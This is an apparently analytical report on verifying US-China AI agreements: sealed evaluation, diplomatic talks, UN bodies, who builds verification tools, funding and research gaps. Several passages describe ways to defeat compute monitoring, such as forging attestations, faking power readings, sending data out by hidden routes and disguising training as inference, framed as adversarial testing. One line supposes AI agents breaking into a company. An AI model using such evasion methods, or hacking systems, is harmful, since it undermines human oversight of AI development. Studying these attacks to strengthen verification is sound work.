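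When one side asks for more certainty, the extra evidence may also reveal valuable secrets, so the prover limits what it shows and some doubt remains. The verifier can use better AI to analyse the evidence it receives, but the same analysis may extract more of the prover's secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand more evidence, which starts the process again.

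Hourly readings from a power meter, for example, show roughly how busy a data centre is. Readings frequent enough to reveal training might also show when a developer began a large run and how often it broke down. If the prover smoothed out its power use with batteries, it would hide those details but also some of the signal the verifier needed. The verifier would then suspect honest sites more often and might ask to send people inside.

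Supporters of verification reply that sealed computers can examine the secret evidence, so the verifier need not see it. One version of this argument, published in Lawfare, is that the enclaves companies already sell are probably good enough to start with. Dong, of Tsinghua University in China, makes a similar case for cryptographic proofs in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, so the idea has support in the research communities of both the United States and China.

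Sealed evaluation answers a large part of the objection. If a verifier holds only hashes, even a much better AI system cannot recover the prover's secrets from them later. But sealed computers do not protect the locations of data centres, what employees say in interviews, or power readings that the verifier has already taken off site. They also make a failed check harder to resolve. If the verifier learns only that there was a mismatch, it will want to know why, and the prover may have to reveal more to clear itself. The two sides could agree beforehand on how much an investigation may reveal, but an honest prover might then be unable to prove its innocence within that limit.

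Sealed evaluation also wouldn't persuade a leading country to take part if it didn't want to warn its rivals. *Proving the Negative* acknowledges that monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A country that believed it was about to win a decisive advantage would refuse to declare its training runs, however well the verifier protected its weights.

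### Weapons and mobile devices

Rules on data centres are easier to verify than rules on drones, because a data centre does not move, draws megawatts of power and holds thousands of chips in one place. An army might own 100,000 drones, each of which may carry a single small processor, move hundreds of kilometres in a day and spend most of its life in storage.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of drones and copy the software, but the army could install something else soon afterwards. The army would object even more to a device that monitored each drone continuously, because it might reveal the drone's position to an enemy or contain a hidden way to disable it. An opponent with a copy of the software would learn how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. No army would send such information to the other side in wartime, when the rule would matter most.

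A rule may also regulate behaviour that outsiders cannot see. Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every attack. A remotely operated drone can look the same as one that selects its own target. Inspectors might confirm that the control station has an approval button, but not that the operator has time to think before pressing it. An army could share hashes of its decision records and reveal some of the records years later, but its enemy could not easily tell whether they were accurate when made.

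These difficulties explain why Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work. States might do better with rules about things inspectors can count, such as launchers. They could also regulate the training of very large models for military use, since that still happens in data centres. Neither approach would control what a small model does once it is in a weapon.

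Negotiators therefore face an awkward choice over whether to exempt military data centres. One of Cankaya's example rules for a US-China agreement would let states use only AI systems on an approved list, even internally. He notes that such rules may need checks strong enough to resist a determined state, especially if they contain no exemption for the military. But an exemption could defeat the purpose of the agreement. If a country with a million H100s exempted 5 per cent of them, those 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Without an exemption, each country would have to allow some form of monitoring at its most secret sites. Sealed evaluation could help, but only if both governments trusted it with military secrets, which requires much more trust than evaluating a commercial model.

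### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to let each other verify anything. Their dialogue dates from a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement.

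War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares what the American and Chinese governments said after President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Chinese account was vaguer, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together against misuse, and that AI must remain under human control.

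The channel was still not working by mid-November. Officials were relying mainly on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

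Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends a 2024 understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the promise. The Chinese news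 agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Without an agreed text, neither side can say exactly which operations count as major or how much involvement is enough, so a verifier would have nothing definite to check.

None of these arrangements limits either country's AI or includes verification or enforcement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* therefore compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and prevent accidents. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, the same year they failed to agree on inspections. A hotline can work between governments that do not trust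 each other because both want to avoid an unintended war, but it does not help if one of them chooses to stay silent.

An incident channel also depends on each government knowing about incidents in its own country. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* casts doubt on whether the US or Chinese government does. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the main US government testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over companies, but that power is divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. If AI agents from an American developer broke into a Chinese company, Washington could warn Beijing only after the developer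 had noticed and chosen to report it.

Improving those domestic powers could be the most realistic next step. Carnegie Endowment (2026) includes a proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country strengthens its own safety measures without waiting for a binding agreement. The proposal is based on the view that an agreement "with real teeth" is probably impossible for now. Each government would gain some of the information and expertise that a treaty would later require, but neither could confirm what the other was doing.

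Politics could still prevent the next step. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position, but two countries could inspect each other without one.

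### What the United Nations can contribute

The UN's work so far has consisted of advice and discussion. In its 2025 brief on verification, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace external oversight.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence about AI's risks and benefits, and the dialogue lets governments discuss policy. Both are limited to non-military uses of AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or demand a company's records. The panel could still help negotiators by giving them a shared account of what AI systems can do, since the United States and China might each distrust an account from the other.

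A UN inspectorate with the IAEA's powers would need a separate agreement. If it reported serious violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, could each veto any response to their own cheating. Scher and colleagues try to avoid depending on such a body by giving the two countries their own council and supporting each one's independent efforts to watch the other. If either found a violation, it could impose sanctions or withdraw from the agreement without waiting for a vote. Smaller countries would have to rely on the two powers' findings unless the treaty also gave them inspectors of their own.

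## Who works on which kind of verification, and where is effort thin?

Any inspectorate would need tested equipment, and few people are building it. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, counted fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers that month. The two estimates are not fully independent, because IFP thanks Milton for commenting on its report. Milton also runs Amodo, the engineering firm with the H200 pilot, and acknowledges that he is promoting his own line of business.

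These counts cover people who develop technical tools, mainly for checking how chips are used. Many more people test models, enforce export controls or collect intelligence. The table includes both groups and gives the furthest stage each actor is known to have reached. The stages are analysis (a written design or argument), prototype (built and tried by its own makers), adversarial test (an independent team tries to defeat the method) and use (somebody relies on the method outside a trial). Several of the university entries come from *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a one-day meeting on verification that the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May. The one adversarial test, described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, is only beginning.

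| Kind of verification | Nonprofits | Governments | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips and sites | Epoch AI, C4ADS: use; MIRI: analysis | US Commerce Department: use | | Nvidia: use |
| Compute accounting | AI Futures Project: analysis | European Commission: use, for single training runs | | Anthropic: use, without an audit |
| Network taps and re-running | MIRI: prototype; RAND: analysis | | Harvard: prototype | Amodo: prototype |
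| Power and other sensors | MATS: prototype | | | Amodo: prototype |
| Attestation and secure chips | OpenMined: prototype | UK and Singapore AI institutes: prototype; a European research institute: adversarial test, starting | Cambridge: prototype; Worcester Polytechnic: analysis | Nvidia, Microsoft: use; Lucid Computing: adversarial test, starting |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | General-Purpose AI Policy Lab: analysis | | Illinois: prototype; Birmingham: analysis | |
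| Model tests and audits | METR, Apollo Research: use | UK and US AI institutes: use | | Accenture: use |
| Testimony and intelligence | RAND: analysis | EU AI Office: use, for whistleblowers | | OpenAI, Anthropic: use, for internal reports |
| Treaty monitoring | MIRI, Safe AI Forum: analysis | UN Scientific Advisory Board: analysis | Oxford: analysis | |

The table does not list every project, and governments and companies keep much of their security work secret, so work may exist even where a cell is blank. Even so, it is fairly clear that the methods in use serve an existing law or a paying customer, while most of the work aimed at a treaty consists of papers and prototypes.

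### Nonprofits and their donors

Nonprofits have concentrated on designing treaties and testing models, which need skilled staff more than expensive machines. IFP estimates that one state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Many of these groups exist because their founders fear a catastrophe from AI, and they depend on donors because there is no market for a treaty that does not yet exist.

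Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verification for international agreements, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, £15 million would buy about six of IFP's rack-scale systems.

The known grants are roughly consistent with his estimate. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants for hardware that could check and enforce rules inside a sealed enclosure. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped build Skype, was to give $2.7 million and the Future of Life Institute $1 million. Three companies were to receive about three-quarters of the total: Earendil ($1.34 million), Amodo ($1.23 million) and TamperSec ($0.46 million). Tallinn's money was all for those companies, while nearly all of the institute's was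 for universities. Tallinn also co-founded the institute, so a small group of connected people decided what to fund.

Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million. If fully paid out, the two rounds would total about £5 million to £11 million. Longview wanted designs that engineers could deploy within one to five years, preferably by updating or adding to existing chips. It said that an ordinary company that isn't looking for ways to break the rules doesn't need such hardware, and that a state willing to cheat openly will probably defeat any device in its possession. It considered the hardware most useful against a prover in between, which would cheat only if it expected to avoid detection. Cankaya designed his system for the same kind of opponent.

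Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has supported AI governance more broadly. Its *Request for Proposals* closed in January 2026. A listing of the call gave typical grants as $200,000 to $2 million a year, but the call also covered law, policy and training programmes, so these figures do not show how much went to verification. The funder expected its giving in this area to grow in 2026 and has since run an incubator for people who want to found organisations in the field.

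The Future of Life Institute initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley that brought together about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. They mostly agreed that the first thing to build was a system much like Cankaya's, with devices added outside the chips and a sealed cluster for checking samples. They thought small demonstrations made from parts already on sale could be realistic enough to be useful. For a network tap, for example, an engineer could use a programmable network card, which is easier to experiment with, or a custom-programmed chip, which is easier to secure.

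The participants described a field that was still tiny and held back by a lack of skilled people, money and coordination. It needed hardware engineers, cryptographers, arms-control veterans, diplomats and people who could sell the equipment. The May meeting attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, over twice IFP's figure for the whole field. It ran alongside a computer security conference, so many attendees probably work mainly on other things, though some may move into verification. MATS's *Lucid Computing* advertises a training stream, led by the start-up of the same name, in which new researchers can design checks on AI workloads or attack secure enclaves.

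### What governments pay for

Governments mostly fund checks that support a policy they already have. The US Commerce Department wants to know whether exported chips reach China, so it demands records from suppliers. The British and American AI institutes test models because their governments want warning of dangerous abilities. No state has agreed to limit training, so no government yet needs equipment to monitor such a limit. Nobody has built that equipment, which makes it hard for diplomats to offer inspections that depend on it.

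IFP wants Congress to raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing centre, from about $15 million to at least $84 million, close to what its British counterpart already gets. CAISI would then have 184 staff, and much of the money would pay for model testing and advice to officials. IFP also recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation set up programmes on AI verification, which suggests that neither had a dedicated one in August.

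Britain spends more, but mainly on related problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced a total of £27 million for alignment research, from its own funds and those of partners such as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. That is nearly twice Milton's upper estimate for all verification research to date. ARIA, the research agency that commissioned the guarantee-processor reports, has committed nearly £50 million to its Scaling Trust programme. The programme aims to let AI agents negotiate securely and verify one another on people's behalf, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena*.

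Some of this could help treaty inspectors. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust* lists funding of £100,000 to £3 million per project for research into security for systems that act in the physical world. But checking a government's account of its data centres is a different problem from having one agent confirm another's identity.

Donors also pay for work that regulators might be expected to fund. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, made five grants in the first half of 2026. It argued that regulators now have the legal authority to test frontier models but still lack the tools to look for the most important risks or to compare results.

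### Universities

Academics have chosen problems close to their existing research. Cryptographers work on proofs, and specialists in hardware security work on tampering. IFP notes that much verification research needs equipment too expensive for a single university laboratory, but these academics can publish their work without owning a data centre.

*AViD Workshop 2026* illustrates the range of work. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers had sped up zero-knowledge proofs over the previous two years. The workshop's organisers think proofs fast enough to keep pace with frontier models are becoming plausible in the coming years, though published systems still take minutes on much smaller models. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for re-running a model's answers despite rounding differences. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute showed ways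 to detect tampering from a chip's physical properties, and Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed cheaper mathematical proofs that hardware and software are free of certain flaws.

A group at the University of Birmingham wants to prove how much computation a training run used. Such a proof is closer than a proof of a single answer to what a limit on training would require, but it is much harder to produce. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* describes a similar project, for which a postdoctoral researcher is seeking donations on Manifund, a public funding site.

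The grants are small. In the 2024 hardware round, the University of Southern California was to receive $512,000 and Oregon State University $271,000, while Worcester Polytechnic and the University of Massachusetts Amherst were to share $233,000. Grants of this size might support a few researchers for a year or two but would not pay for a rack of AI chips.

### Companies

Chip makers and cloud companies have taken up attestation because customers will pay to protect their data. AI developers have a related reason to prove which model produced an answer, because an insider who secretly altered a model could harm the company as well as its users. A signed answer would make the change easier to detect. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of weights.

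Developers have less reason to pay for tools that would limit them, even if they want a limit, because one company would bear the cost while its rivals shared the benefit. Milton complains that developers write blog posts about verification while each waits for someone else to begin, though he says Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest.

Leading AI developers' shared spending has gone mainly to model testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 by leading developers and philanthropists. Some of its grants pay for tests of whether AI agents can hack or carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, far more than is known to be available for checking chips. A developer learns about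 its own product from an evaluation, whereas a network tap mainly reassures other people.

That leaves small firms to build the equipment. Amodo and Lucid Computing depend partly on grants and could later sell to data centres if governments or customers demanded the checks, which gives them a reason to favour designs with commercial uses. Lucid offers researchers free access to a test site in a working data centre in California, but its *AI Infra Field Guide* describes a single cabinet with no guaranteed AI chips.

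### Who works on this in China?

The Berkeley participants found a small but growing AI safety community in mainland China, but almost nobody there working on verification for treaties. They also said that China's leading AI companies mostly did not express serious concern about the risks in public, and they could not tell whether the companies were unconcerned or cautious about speaking. Chinese officials have been somewhat more open. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI development to driving on an expressway, where the driver needs to know that the brakes work before accelerating.

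Later work is more encouraging. Chinese researchers helped write the November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues on US-China verification, and Dong, of Tsinghua University, has argued for cryptographic proofs of AI safety. Senior scientists from Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab sit on the steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The committee covers AI safety as a whole, so its membership shows contact between scientists but is little evidence of Chinese work on verification. Mindermann is also an author of the November paper, which suggests that few people connect the two countries' research.

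None of this is an engineering programme. Chinese chip designers and cryptographers may well be doing relevant work for other purposes, as their American counterparts are, and a state programme might be secret. But the public work on retrofitted devices comes from Western firms and researchers, which could become a political problem. If Chinese engineers first see the equipment during negotiations, they will have to test all of it before their government can trust it, and they may want a different design. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI development despite the rivalry, so joint projects on verification would have some precedent.

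### Where the work is thinnest

The best-documented shortage is in adversarial testing. According to Lucid Computing, a review by Amodo found good progress on the basic algorithms for re-running work but rated almost everything else needed for a working system as behind schedule. That included the security of the re-running servers and ways to confirm that a network tap is properly installed. Testing whether disguise or sabotage could defeat re-running had not started.

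Lucid's project should help over the next 18 months. Its first set-up has two servers and 16 H100s, and the red team may forge attestations, fake power readings and send data out by hidden routes. Lucid plans to add re-running later. It says the result will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Much less work addresses false alarms and how to investigate them. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent, and its system must detect chips that are moved without permission, but its published targets do not include a maximum rate of false alarms. Inspectors could not use a detector without knowing how often it raises false alarms. They would also have to decide whether a mismatch was an error or a violation, and Cankaya left open how they should do so. Laboratory tests can measure the false alarm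 rate, but writing the rules for investigations will require lawyers and former inspectors, who were among the people the Berkeley group was short of.

It is harder to tell how much effort goes into finding hidden sites. Lucid's testbed cannot cover undeclared computing, and neither can any other device that a prover has to install. Intelligence agencies have satellites and informants but do not publish how well these work. IFP urges American agencies to prioritize finding foreign AI chips and learning how their owners use them, much as they track nuclear material. That could mean the agencies are doing too little, or only that IFP, like other outsiders, cannot see what they do. Outsiders can confirm only that nobody has published a measurement of how often a search would succeed.

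The field's focus on Nvidia chips is a weakness. Amodo and Lucid are running their pilots on them, Cankaya tested exact re-running only on them, and Longview asked for enclosures that fit them. That focus is reasonable for a small field, since Nvidia sells most AI chips, but Google trains models on chips of its own design, and Chinese companies are buying more chips made in China. Power meters and network taps should need less adaptation for other chips because they sit outside the chip, while attestation and exact re-running depend on details of each chip that its maker may keep secret.

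Training has also received less attention than inference. The May workshop focused on proving which model is running, because current methods can do this and customers want it. Its organisers listed evidence about training as a direction for future research. A pacing agreement would need that evidence sooner, because it would restrict training and research far more than serving models to customers.

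Researchers have written definitions and sample ledgers for sorting research by purpose, but have done little to test whether the sorting works. IFP proposes prizes for software that recognises a type of job from power readings and similar data. Such software might distinguish training from inference, but not safety research from capabilities research. An inexpensive first experiment would ask several experienced researchers to classify the same few hundred job records and measure how often they agreed. If they often disagreed, a rule that depended on the distinction would be hard to apply reliably, however good the sensors were.

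There is also no institution to receive an international finding. European and American regulators can receive reports under their own laws, but none of them could judge a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The two governments' dialogue includes no agreed right of access to data centres. Before it began, Asia Society warned that disputes over access and verification could hamper it. Creating an inspectorate may be premature before anyone has agreed on a rule, but governments could still decide who would hold the evidence, who could see it, and how an accused state could reply. Those choices affect what engineers need to build.

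### The American plan

IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would decide what needs verifying and by when, give grants, and share expensive hardware. It argues that no organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready if governments need them soon. Without these tools, governments that wanted an agreement would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and "pacing" AI development could come to mean pausing it completely.

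The consortium would hold two kinds of prize competition. Small prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as speeding up cryptographic proofs. In a larger contest, each team would run real AI jobs on its own cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for about 700 H100-class chips. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. They could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught or by proving that another team had broken one.

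This contest could produce data the field lacks on how often determined cheats succeed and, if the organisers also penalised false accusations, how often honest teams come under suspicion. The teams would still be weaker than a state, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to attack the next stage, a pilot data centre built for verification. IFP doesn't estimate the cost of that data centre, but it cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept of a related facility, designed to protect model weights from foreign governments.

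In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) welcomes IFP's recommendations as a way to give countries, especially the United States, more options as AI systems become more powerful. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so at least one senior figure at a leading developer supports the plan. The companies know the hardware and could donate machines, but their role is also a reason for caution because they would help choose which of their own activities a verifier could check.

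A more serious objection is that the plan pursues cooperation and competition at once. The report also recommends more spying on Chinese AI companies and tighter chip controls to extend America's lead. Beijing would have good reason to distrust equipment developed under the US government's direction and tested by its intelligence agencies. IFP does propose discussing the choice of technologies with China from the start. Publishing the designs would also help, because Chinese engineers could then build their own versions.

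The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether better verification tools would change anyone's policy. Some thought verification would answer the main argument for racing, which is that rivals cannot be trusted to slow down. Others thought governments currently see more to gain than to fear from faster AI, and that being able to check an agreement would not change that. Even sceptics can accept the case for some early research, because a government that changed its mind after a disaster could not get a tested system in a few weeks.

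### The British plan

Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute to begin as an outside reviewer of existing pilots, including his own in Sheffield. Its staff could try to disguise training as inference and see whether the checks detected it. The institute would then award grants, possibly with ARIA, and create its own verification team. In 2027 it would host joint experiments with companies and other governments. Milton thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

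He cites as a precedent the mock weapons inspections that the British government held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990, to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The government could hold similar mock inspections at publicly funded computing centres, where it would not need another state's permission.

Milton's firm could gain directly from the grants, and he expects a large market if every AI data centre eventually needs this equipment. That market depends on laws or agreements that do not exist. His claim that Britain could gain important international leverage within weeks looks optimistic. He says himself that the country trains no frontier models and has not managed to build large data centres, so it has little to offer in a bargain over either. China might also doubt that Britain would be neutral, because it is a close American ally and the two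 share an intelligence network.

Developers give the institute early access to their models voluntarily, and they might become less open if its staff were also designing inspections to police them. A separate team could reduce that risk. The risk is small for the initial review, because the institute would be attacking Amodo's equipment and would need no new access to anyone's models. Milton says the review could begin without funding for outside groups. It would also give the field a second government-backed red team, and the institute already employs people with the right skills.
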